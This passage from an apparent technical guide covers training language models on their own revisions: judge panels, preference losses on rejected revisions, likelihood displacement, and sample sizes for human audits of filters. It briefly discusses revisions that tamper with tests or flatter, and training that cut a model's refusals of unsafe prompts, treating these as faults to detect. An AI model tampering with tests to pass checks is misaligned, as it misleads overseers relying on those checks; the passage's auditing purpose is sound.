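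If labelled data is available, it is worth comparing the panel with a single better judge. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 reduce the typical error by about 18%, so a single judge with errors 18% smaller would be as good. In the voting example with the same correlation, one judge with t = 0.93 and f = 0.27 would match the majority of three. Changing how the existing judge works may improve it enough without a new model. In Anand's experiment, one judge that compared answers ranked systems more reliably than a panel of nine that scored each answer separately.

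A developer with a panel may do better to replace a member than to add one. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and swapped out one or two. In all eight cases they tried, at least one swap raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel's errors more diverse. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. They chose and scored these panels on the same items, so some of the accuracy gain may be due to chance. A developer should choose the panel on one set of human-checked revisions and compare it with the best single judge on another set.

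## Learning from rejected revisions

Strict filters and panels that require a unanimous vote reject many revisions. Discarding these revisions wastes information, because a revision that made an answer worse shows a specific mistake, often in text that otherwise matches the original answer.

Fine-tuning on rejected revisions labeled as bad does not work well. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) trained models on insecure code surrounded by warnings not to use it. The models wrote vulnerable code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the code without warnings and 16.7% with neither kind of training. They also copied the warnings. The training loss therefore has to treat rejected text differently, by making it less likely, giving it little weight or using it only as context for a better answer.

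### Preference pairs from revisions

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate preference model. Write p for the model in training and p₀ for a frozen copy from before training. Each text y gets a score

s(y) = β · log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

where β is a constant such as 0.1. The loss for a pair is

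L = −log σ( s(better) − s(worse) )

This is the loss for training a preference model, except that the score is now the change in the model's own log-probability. Both scores start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training raises the better text's log-probability by 5 and lowers the worse text's by 5, the scores differ by 1 and the loss drops to 0.31. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

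β · σ( s(worse) − s(better) ) · [ ∇log p(better) − ∇log p(worse) ]

where ∇ marks the direction that raises a log-probability fastest. The factor σ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when the scores differ by 1, so training concentrates on pairs the model has not yet learned.

Suppose a model wrongly answers that 2100 is a leap year, and the filter accepts a revision that corrects the mistake. With the revision as the preferred text, DPO makes the correction more likely and the mistake less likely, whereas plain fine-tuning trains only on the correction.

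Suppose the model's original answer is a correct "no", but a mistaken critique leads the model to change it to "yes", and the filter rejects the revision. The original then becomes the better text in a preference pair. Fine-tuning on the original alone would teach the model almost nothing, because it already writes such answers. Training on the pair also pushes the model away from the mistake it made when revising.

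The prompt x should include the draft and the request to improve it, so that the model learns to leave good drafts alone when it revises. Zeng and colleagues used a term like this in training their refiner. Whichever answer of a pair served as the draft, the model learned to prefer the better one, which meant repeating the draft if it was already better.

Some prompts should not produce a preference pair. In Zhang's experiment, a perfect verifier would have turned Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K revisions into 381 pairs that favour the revision and 44 that favour the original. In another 708 cases both versions were wrong, and pairing them would have taught the model to prefer one wrong answer to another. Both versions were right in the remaining 186, and pairing equally good answers can also do harm.

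### When both texts lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the first example, it would also have fallen to 0.31 if the better text's log-probability had dropped by 5 and the worse text's by 15. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a drop in the better text's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability has to go to other texts, which may be worse than either.

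Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely. In experiments that used a single prompt and one-word answers, OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", but the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. This probably happens because training moves the model along the difference between its internal vectors for the two words. What the vectors have in common mostly cancels, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

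Something similar happens when a revision is nearly identical to its original. Up to the first changed word, the two texts have the same probabilities, so the loss doesn't raise the probability of the shared opening. After the change, the contexts are still similar, so the upward push on one text partly cancels the downward push on the other.

Preference training can reduce the behaviour it is meant to encourage. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it to prefer refusals. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and a preference model chose the better one. Training cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the refusal was the preferred answer in every pair that had only one. A revision pipeline could produce similar pairs if it treated every revision that was no better than its original as a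 bad example.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over each text, giving H⁺ for the better text and H⁻ for the worse one, and compute

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A higher score predicts a larger loss of probability for the better text. If H⁺ has length 2, the score is −4 when H⁻ is at right angles to it, 0 when the two are equal, and 4 when H⁻ points the same way but is twice as long. In high-scoring pairs, the worse text was often longer than the better one, so pairing an original with a longer rejected revision may be especially risky.

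When the researchers trained models on subsets of a preference data set grouped by CHES score, the size of the drop followed the order of the scores exactly. The number of edits between the texts did not predict the drop, although *Smaug* (2024) had found the failure especially in data sets where that number was low. So counting changed words is not a reliable way to find the pairs that cause the drop.

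Several remedies exist:

- **Remove similar pairs.** Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back.
- **Add ordinary fine-tuning.** Adding the usual loss on the better text also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than removing pairs did.
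- **Protect the better text.** *Smaug* changes the DPO loss to keep the better text's probability high.
- **Score each text separately.** D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, propose APO-zero, with the loss −σ(s(better)) + σ(s(worse)). It decreases only when the better text gains probability or the worse one loses it.

### An experiment with minimal revisions

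D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested these losses on pairs made by revision. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo improved each answer while changing as little as possible. The researchers always treated the revision as the better text and did not filter the pairs. They then trained Llama on the pairs for 18 epochs and tested it after each epoch on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points.

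| Training loss | June 2024 questions | August 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on revisions only | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| DPO | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| APO-zero | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| APO-down (lowers both texts, the worse one more) | −5.2 | −3.6 |

Every row used the same pairs, so the differences come from the loss. The first figure for fine-tuning is doubtful, because the paper gives the same figure for a different data set. The DPO results also depended heavily on which questions the researchers used.

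Keeping the edits small helped. When GPT-4-turbo revised Llama's answers, the gain on the June questions was 7.7 points, compared with at most 2.5 when it wrote new answers. This need not conflict with Razin and colleagues' advice to use clearly different pairs, because a small edit shows the model precisely what to change, and the danger of similar pairs comes from a loss that lets the better text lose probability. GPT-4-turbo was also much stronger than Llama, so its small revisions probably improved the answers more than self-revisions would.

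D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the preferred texts are better than what the model already writes. This fits accepted revisions but not originals, which the model wrote itself. For an original paired with a rejected revision, a loss that keeps the original's probability steady and lowers the revision's seems more suitable. The experiment did not include such pairs. Zeng and colleagues' data probably did, since their preference model could pick the original as the best answer, but they did not measure how much those pairs contributed.

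### Which mistakes are worth learning from

A wrong solution to a math problem usually contains many correct steps, and training on an ordinary preference pair penalizes them along with the mistakes. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* that training on such pairs of correct and incorrect solutions was no better than fine-tuning on correct solutions alone.

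They then looked for the step where each wrong solution went wrong. From each step, they had the model finish the solution several times and estimated its chance of still reaching the right answer. If the chances after each of four steps were 90%, 85%, 10% and 10%, they would cut the solution off after the third step and use the shortened version as the worse solution in the pair. Trained on these pairs, the model did as well as one fine-tuned on about eight times as many problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions helped only as much as doubling the number of problems.

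Comparing a revision with the original shows where they differ. A developer could cut off a rejected revision after its first harmful change, so that training does not penalise the sound text that follows.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of wrong solution, starting from three models already trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each pair had a correct solution from the model itself as the better text. The worse text was either one of the model's ordinary wrong solutions or a plausible one, written by a separate model trained to produce convincing reasoning with a wrong answer. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, recalculated because the paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

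| Model | Before further training | Fine-tuned on wrong solutions | Pairs with ordinary wrong solutions | Pairs with plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 43.3 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Ordinary wrong solutions made all three models worse, while plausible ones improved each model by less than one point. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. A rejected revision of a good answer is often plausible without any special training, because it keeps most of the good answer's text.

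Bad examples may be most useful late in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split the DPO loss into a part that raises the probability of the better text and a part that lowers the probability of the worse one, and measured how each moved the model towards its final answers. On prompts unlike the training data, the first part moved the model towards those answers early in training and the second part did so later. A version of DPO that gradually shifted weight from the first part to the second beat standard DPO on every model they tried. But removing the bad examples from the early stage lowered the model's win rate, so they seem to restrain the model usefully even then.

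### Using rejections without a pair

A rejected revision can also serve as a bad example on its own, which is useful when the original is no better. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe a method, KTO, that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. It pushes the scores of good answers above a reference level and those of bad answers below it. The reference level depends on how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point.

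Negative preference optimisation, which Wang and colleagues also studied, reduces the instability caused by giving bad answers a negative weight. It shrinks the weight on a bad answer once its probability has fallen well below its starting value.

A safer option is to show the model the worse text as context and train it to write the better one, as He and colleagues did with failed attempts. Zeng and colleagues added a similar term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. With this term, three rounds of revision raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.9% to 20.0%. Without it, revision lowered the win rate from 15.9% to 13.8%. The term trains the model to correct poor drafts but does not directly make them less likely.

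Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, combine context with weighting in a method called RISE. The model attempts a problem several times in a row, with its earlier attempts in view. For each attempt, the researchers obtain an improved answer, either from a stronger model or by picking the best of several samples from the model itself. The weight on an answer with reward r is

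weight = exp( r / τ )

where τ controls how much better answers count. With τ = 1, a correct answer (r = 1) has a weight of 2.7 and a wrong one (r = 0) has a weight of 1. With τ = 0.5, the weights are 7.4 and 1. Qu and colleagues also adjust for the average reward on each problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.

In their experiments, training on all attempts worked better than training only on successful ones, though the success-only set was also smaller. One round of training on Llama-3-8B's own samples raised its first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from 45.3% to 65.6%, and accuracy reached 73.8% after five attempts. A majority vote over five separate first attempts gave 80.7%, so much of the benefit came from better first answers rather than from revising.

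Under this formula, a wrong answer still has a positive weight, so training makes it somewhat more likely, though less so than a correct one. This limits the damage when the filter rejects a good revision, but the model learns to avoid mistakes less directly than it would from a pair.

### What a false rejection costs

When a filter wrongly rejects a good revision, plain filtered fine-tuning just omits it from the training data, but a developer who uses rejected revisions as bad examples trains the model against it.

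The earlier filter keeps 90% of good revisions and 30% of bad ones. If 60% of 10,000 revisions are good, it rejects 600 good revisions and 2,800 bad ones, so 17.6% of the 3,400 rejected revisions are good. If the developer pairs each rejected revision with its original and labels the original as better, 600 pairs will train the model to prefer the worse answer. The 1,200 bad revisions that the filter accepts also produce wrong pairs, for a total of 1,800 out of 10,000.

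The share of good revisions among the rejected ones depends on how good the reviser is. By the odds formula, with the rejection rates 1 − t and 1 − f in place of t and f, the same filter gives:

| Good revisions before filtering | Good ones rejected | Bad ones rejected | Share of rejected revisions that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 700 | 56% |
| 60% | 600 | 2,800 | 18% |
| 30% | 300 | 4,900 | 6% |

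Most of the best reviser's rejected revisions are good. A weak filter causes the same problem with an average reviser. If 60% of revisions were good and the filter had Skywork-8B's 54.2% accuracy on close pairs, with the same error rate on good and bad revisions, about 56% of the revisions it rejected would be good. Training on its rejections would do more harm than good.

Di and colleagues provide some direct evidence of the damage from treating correct solutions as rejected. In one test, they stopped requiring the worse solution in each pair to be wrong, so both solutions could be correct. Training Qwen2.5-7B on these pairs lowered its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 27.0, whereas training on pairs that met the requirement raised it to 34.5. The paper does not report how many of the supposedly worse solutions were correct, so the result does not show how many false rejections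 a pipeline can tolerate.

Training on rejected revisions can also make a filter's biases more harmful. Suppose a filter marks down expressed doubt and so rejects revisions that add warranted caution. Plain fine-tuning only leaves those revisions out, but preference training teaches the model to avoid the caution.

### When discarding is safer

One compromise is to train only against revisions that score well below the filter's threshold. In the bell-curve example used earlier to compare thresholds, the filter with a threshold of 0.1 rejects 3,264 revisions, of which 34% are good. Of these, 771 score below −1, and 18% of those are good. Only 99 score below −2, and 8% of those are good. To do this, the developer has to save the scores of rejected revisions as well as accepted ones. CuratorKIT, an open-source data library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), stores each rejected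 example with the reason for its rejection.

However, the revisions with the lowest scores tend to have obvious faults, and Di and colleagues' results suggest that a model learns little from obvious mistakes. A verifier can supply more useful examples because it can identify a plausible answer as wrong with near certainty. The developer should still check first whether it rejected correct answers because they were in an unusual format or because the tests required unstated details.

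Discarding rejected revisions is the better default when the filter is a preference model or a judge with unknown error rates, when most revisions are good, or when the revision and the original differ mainly in style. It is also safer when the original is poor. Training on preference pairs is most promising when an exact check shows that the original was right and the revision made it wrong. Even then, the developer should compare the result with plain fine-tuning on the same accepted revisions, and track the log-probability of the better texts during training to catch displacement early.

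## Human spot checks and their sample sizes

Training on accepted revisions and against rejected ones is safe only if the filter has misclassified few revisions in each group. The filter's output doesn't show how many it misclassified, so people have to read a sample from each group and judge the revisions independently.

### What an audit should estimate

A spot check can estimate the precision of the kept set, the share of good revisions among the rejects, and the rate of particular faults, such as flattery or tampering with tests. Sampling only the kept set, which is all that enters the training data, gives the precision but not the true-positive rate.

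In the earlier worked example, the filter keeps 5,400 good revisions and 1,200 bad ones out of 10,000. The 3,400 rejects could contain few good revisions or many:

| Good revisions among the rejects | Precision of the kept set | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 81.8% | 90% | 30% |
| 2,600 | 81.8% | 67.5% | 60% |

The kept set is the same in both rows, so the developer could not determine which row is correct even by reading all 6,600 kept revisions. In the lower row, 80% of the revisions were good before filtering, and the filter raises that share by less than two percentage points while discarding 2,600 good revisions.

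A sample of the rejects supplies the missing number. If the filter keeps K revisions with precision P and rejects R revisions, of which a share q are good, then

t = K·P / (K·P + R·q) and f = K·(1 − P) / (K·(1 − P) + R·(1 − q))

Even a small sample helps. If reviewers read 100 rejects and find 18 good ones, the true share of good ones among all rejects is probably between 12% and 27%. Combined with the known precision, that range puts t between 86% and 93%, which rules out the lower row.

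### Sample sizes for precision

If reviewers read n kept revisions chosen at random, the share they find good will fall within d of the true precision P about 95% of the time, where d = 1.96 · √(P(1 − P)/n). Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² · P(1 − P) / d²

To estimate a precision of 90% to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, the developer needs to check 385 revisions (3.8416 × 0.09 / 0.0009 = 384.2, rounded up). Halving the margin quadruples the sample to about 1,540. A precision closer to 50% also requires a larger sample. At 80%, for example, the developer needs 683 revisions for the original 3-point margin. The size of the kept set hardly affects the sample size, which is still 385 for a million kept revisions and 364 for 6,600.

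Comparing two filters takes a larger sample, because both estimates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between precisions P₁ and P₂, the developer needs, for each filter,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂) ] / (P₁ − P₂)²

For 85% and 90%, this is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 revisions per filter. With 385 per filter, the developer would miss the difference nearly half the time.

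If both filters judged the same revisions, it is much cheaper to read only those on which they disagree. In the earlier example with three judges and equal harm and benefit, the majority vote was better than unanimity because more than half (66%) of the revisions on which they differed were good. The developer therefore needs to test one proportion against a fixed value, a problem covered in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.66,

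n = [ 1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ 75

Reading 75 revisions settles which filter to use, though it does not give the precision of either.

### Rare faults

A fault can matter even if it is too rare to affect the precision noticeably. In Countdown-Code, for example, 1.2% of examples seeded test tampering. If a share r of the kept revisions has the fault, the probability that a random sample of n contains no revisions with the fault is (1 − r)ⁿ.

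Suppose reviewers read 300 revisions and find no faults. Solving (1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.99% on the fault rate r. If the rate were higher, a sample of 300 would include at least one faulty revision more than 95% of the time. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, which is close for samples larger than about 30. One faulty revision in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

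To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a 1.2% fault, the developer needs

n = log 0.05 / log 0.988 = 248.1, so 249 revisions

A developer who read a sample of 100 examples from the Countdown-Code data would have had a 30% chance of finding none of its nearly 190 tampered solutions. For faults that leave a recognisable trace, such as an edited test file, an automatic search of the whole kept set is better than any sample. Human reading is useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to search for.

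### Intervals for small and clustered samples

The formulas for precision rely on a normal approximation, which is fine for planning but poor for reporting results from small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often. The approximation also fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If all 20 revisions in a sample are good, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

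A 95% exact interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 20 good revisions out of 20, it runs from 83% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. That is sensible advice for general reporting, but the exact interval is safer when a handful of faults will decide whether to train, because its coverage never drops below the stated level. Standard statistical software computes all of these intervals.

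All these intervals assume that the sampled revisions are independent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* audited 2,821 suspect programs and found 47.6% of them wrong. Treating the programs as independent would give a 95% interval of 45.7% to 49.4%. But many came from the same tasks, and accounting for this gives an interval of 36.4% to 60.5%, as wide as one from about 66 independent programs. An audit should therefore sample prompts first and read one revision from each. If several prompts were written from the same template, the audit may also need to sample only one of them.

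### Stratified samples

A developer can get more from the same number of labels by dividing the revisions into groups, or strata, and sampling each one separately. Useful strata include ranges of the filter's score, types of prompt, and whether two filters agree. If stratum h contains N_h of the N revisions and reviewers find a share p_h of its sample good, the overall estimate is

P = Σ_h (N_h / N) · p_h

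The weights come from the full data, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the developer samples some strata more heavily than others.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share of the revisions. Neyman allocation instead makes the number of labels proportional to N_h · S_h, where S_h is the standard deviation of the human labels within the stratum. For good-or-bad labels, S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)), which is largest when half the revisions are good. Here are both rules for 400 labels on the 6,600 kept revisions, with made-up shares:

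| Stratum | Revisions | Good | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores, filters agree | 4,000 | 95% | 242 | 168 |
| Lower scores, filters agree | 2,000 | 70% | 121 | 177 |
| Filters disagree | 600 | 33% | 37 | 55 |

A simple random sample of 400 would estimate the precision to within 3.8 points, the proportional sample to within 3.3 and the Neyman sample to within 3.1. A simple random sample would need about 600 labels to match the Neyman sample.

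Leaving out the weights would bias the estimate. If reviewers of the Neyman sample found 160, 124 and 18 good revisions in the three strata, the unweighted share would be 302 out of 400, or 75.5%. The weighted estimate would be 81.9%, close to the true 81.8%.

Neyman allocation requires S_h, which nobody knows before the audit. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes learning it as the labels come in. Guessing it from the judge's confidence is risky. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) simulated audits on existing data by hiding the human labels and revealing only those each method selected. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect of allocating by the judge's confidence ranged from a 49.5% reduction in mean squared error to a 71.7% increase, compared with proportional allocation.

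In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top stratum were good, so the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to five, but only 77% of the answers were good. A filter's highest scores also deserve suspicion, because they don't distinguish confident mistakes from easy cases. Looking at where filters disagree helps find doubtful revisions but misses the errors the filters share, so the stratum where they agree still needs a substantial sample.

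Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation within score strata, which doesn't require guessing S_h. In their three collections of answer comparisons, leaving out the score strata raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62%. Using too many strata can also raise the error. With 100 labels, one design had 40 strata, 30 of them with only two labels each, and halving the number of score ranges lowered the error.

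Strata by prompt type guarantee enough labels to judge each type separately. In the earlier example, where the reviser and the filter shared a misconception, the kept set's precision was 82% overall but 33% on one topic. A hundred labels per type would easily expose a gap of that size.

### Combining human and automatic labels

A model judge can label the whole kept set cheaply, but its errors bias the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small human-labelled sample to estimate that bias and subtract it. Let Y be a human label and Ŷ the judge's label, each 1 for good and 0 for bad. With n revisions labelled by both and N others labelled only by the judge,

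estimate = (mean of Ŷ over the N) − (mean of Ŷ − Y over the n)

and the 95% margin is

1.96 · √( Var(Ŷ − Y)/n + Var(Ŷ)/N )

The margin of error shrinks when the judge usually agrees with people, because Ŷ − Y is then mostly zero and has little variance. A poor judge widens the margin but does not bias the estimate.

Suppose people and a judge both label 300 random revisions from the kept set:

| | Person: good | Person: bad |
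|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 240 | 18 |
| Judge: bad | 6 | 36 |

People approve 82% of the sample and the judge approves 86%, so the judge's approval rate is 4 points too high. If the judge approves 88% of the other 6,300 kept revisions, the corrected estimate is 88 − 4 = 84%. People and the judge disagree on 8% of the sample, so Var(Ŷ − Y) = 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784, and the corrected estimate has a margin of 3.3 points. The human labels alone would give 82% with a margin of 4.3 points, and reducing that margin to 3.3 would take about 530 human labels.

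For this calculation, the developer needs either another judge or the filter's numerical score. The filter's accept-or-reject verdict provides no information here because the filter accepted every revision in the kept set.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ that sets how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = (mean of Y over the n) + λ · (mean of Ŷ over the N − mean of Ŷ over the n)

Setting λ = 0 gives the human estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. The data determine the best value, which is about 0.75 in the example.

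An older method, the Rogan-Gladen correction, uses the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. If the judge approves a share p of all revisions, then p = t·P + f·(1 − P), so

P = (p − f) / (t − f)

In the example, t = 240/246 and f = 18/54, which gives 85.1%. The four estimates compare as follows:

| Method | Estimated precision | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 82.0% | 4.3 points |
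| Prediction-powered inference | 84.0% | 3.3 points |
| The same with λ = 0.75 | 83.5% | 3.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 85.1% | 4.1 points |

The last three generally fall in this order. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen, and that with good-or-bad labels the best λ makes prediction-powered inference as precise as any method can be.

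Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the developer wants to reuse old labels on a new batch. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the estimate stays unbiased when the share of good answers changes, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is good. If a filter with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 accepts 66% of a new batch, the formula gives (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 60% good revisions, without any new human labels.

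That condition often fails when a different model writes the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured t − f for one judge on biology questions and got 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Using one model's rates for both ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. In the filter example, if f had risen from 0.3 to 0.4, the true share of good revisions would be 52%, not 60%. A developer who changes the reviser should collect new labels.

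Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how far a judge can reduce the number of human reviews needed. If a study using only human labels would need n* of them, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's, then even unlimited automatic ratings cannot reduce the number of human labels below n*·(1 − ρ²). With ρ² = 0.7, for example, 65 human reviews and 2,000 automatic ratings are equivalent to 200 human reviews. The judge in the table above has ρ² of about 0.5 and would cut the 385 labels needed for a 3-point margin to about 200. The estimate of ρ² has to come from kept revisions, because a judge that easily spots terrible revisions may do much worse once the filter has removed them.

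The savings from stratifying and correcting overlap because both methods use the same information in the judge's scores. Without score strata, a fitted correction cut the mean squared error by 5% to 38% in Liu and colleagues' answer comparisons. Once they divided each group of items into ten score ranges, even the best linear correction removed only 1% to 5% more across all their main tests. A developer who can plan the sample in advance may as well stratify by score and take the weighted average, and keep the correction for labels already collected at random. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines the two methods and reports clear gains in simulations where the judge's bias or noise differed between strata, so combining them may be worthwhile with a few broad strata such as prompt types.

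### Reviewers make mistakes too

Reviewers have biases, although everything so far has treated their labels as the truth. To prevent some of these biases, reviewers should not know which text is the revision, what score it got or whether the filter kept it. This means mixing kept and rejected revisions in one queue and randomizing whether the original or the revision comes first.

A second reviewer should independently label at least part of the sample, because labelling more items does not remove a single reviewer's bias. Anand shows that a single model judge's bias towards particular systems remains however many questions it scores, and the same algebra applies to people.

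The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa depends on how common bad revisions are, so it helps to report the underlying counts with it. Suppose two reviewers each call 90 of 100 revisions good and agree on 90 of the 100. If they had each called revisions good at random 90% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. They agree on only five of the 15 revisions that at least one of them called bad. If each had called half the revisions good, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

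Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so the developer can mix in control items whose status is known, such as programs that an exact check has passed or failed. The reviewers' verdicts on these items give estimates of their own t and f, and the Rogan-Gladen formula uses them to correct the approval rate. If reviewers approve 95% of good revisions and 20% of bad ones, and they approve 90% of the sample, the corrected precision is (0.90 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.70 / 0.75 = 93.3%. If they approve 60% of the sample, it is 53.3%. The correction also divides the margin of error by 0.75, so a margin of 3 points becomes 4, and uncertainty about the reviewers' rates widens it further.

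Reviewers' mistakes matter most when a fault is rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 1.2% of revisions. To have a 95% chance of finding it at least once, reviewers who never miss it need to read 249 revisions, while reviewers who notice it only 80% of the time need to read 311. If the second group also reports the fault in 1% of the revisions that don't have it, about half of their reports will be false alarms. Someone should therefore recheck every report before the developer acts on it.

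### The human checks in the SWE-Gym audit

The audit of SWE-Gym's coding tasks shows how much a small, careful check can establish. Language models had made the audit's original judgements, and Zhang and colleagues tested them on 105 items. Two of the researchers labelled the items independently, without AI assistance and without seeing the models' verdicts. They included 30 controls, which were test conditions the models had not flagged as unfair. Kappa was 0.89 for the test conditions and 0.86 for the fixes, which is high. These are the exact 95% intervals for the results:

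| Item | Researchers' verdict | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 conditions the models flagged as unfair | Both judged 33 unfair | 58% to 85% |
| 30 controls | One judged 3 unfair | 2% to 27% |
| | The other judged 1 unfair | 0.1% to 17% |
| 15 fixes the models counted as wrong | One judged 10 wrong | 38% to 88% |
| | The other judged 12 wrong | 52% to 96% |

The intervals for flagged conditions and controls are far apart, so the models' flags clearly help predict which conditions the researchers found unfair. Without the controls, a reader could not rule out that the researchers found most conditions unfair whether or not the models had flagged them.

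The sample is too small to estimate any of the rates precisely. The models counted 26.1% of passing fixes as wrong. If only 38% to 88% of those were wrong, the true rate would be between 10% and 23%, plus any wrong fixes among those the models left undetermined. Estimating the 73% rate for flagged conditions to within 5 percentage points would have taken about 300 items instead of 45.

The 73% must also be reweighted to describe the whole collection. Both researchers agreed with the models on all eight flagged conditions from tasks the model never solved, but on only 25 of 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. Most of the flawed tasks in the pool from which the researchers drew their original training set were never solved, so the unweighted 73% probably understates how often the flags were right.

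Zhang and colleagues also sampled the tasks that their audit had cleared, which corresponds to reading the items a filter rejected. They ran 79 of these through the full process, this time with models as reviewers, and found that two had an unfair test. The exact confidence interval for that rate is 0.3% to 8.8%.

### Rules set in advance

A developer who has already paid for 10,000 revisions will be inclined to find an audit's result acceptable. Setting the rule for accepting or rejecting the revisions before anyone reads one guards against this. Factories have long used such rules for batches of goods. In the basic form, described in the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the inspector checks n items and accepts the batch if at most c are defective.

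For a revision filter, two cut-offs give three outcomes. Suppose that bad revisions do three times as much harm as good ones do good, so training on the kept set is worse than training on the originals if more than 25% of it is bad. The developer reads 385 kept revisions, accepts the batch if at most 48 are bad (12.5%), stops if 97 or more are bad (just over 25%), and tightens the filter otherwise. The outcome then depends on the true share of bad revisions:

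| Truly bad | Accept | Tighten | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 15% | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 25% | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| 30% | 0% | 2% | 98% |

The developer should work out a table like this first, because it may show that the sample is too small to distinguish the cases that matter. Stopping means training on none of the batch until someone finds out whether the reviser, the filter or the instructions are at fault.

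Tightening the threshold is only worthwhile if the filter's scores separate the remaining bad revisions from the good ones. Reviewers can check this by reading extra revisions just above and just below the threshold. If a bad revision does three times as much harm as a good one does good, about 75% of these revisions should be good, and if fewer are, the threshold should be tightened. If the share of good revisions is about the same at every score, moving the threshold will not help and the filter needs replacing.

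Serious faults need a separate rule. For tampering with tests, a developer might stop the batch if a sample of 249 revisions contains even one confirmed case, then search the whole kept set for more. This rule would stop a batch 95% of the time if 1.2% of its revisions had the fault, but also about 22% of the time if only 0.1% did. Stopping at such a low rate is reasonable if the search takes little effort.

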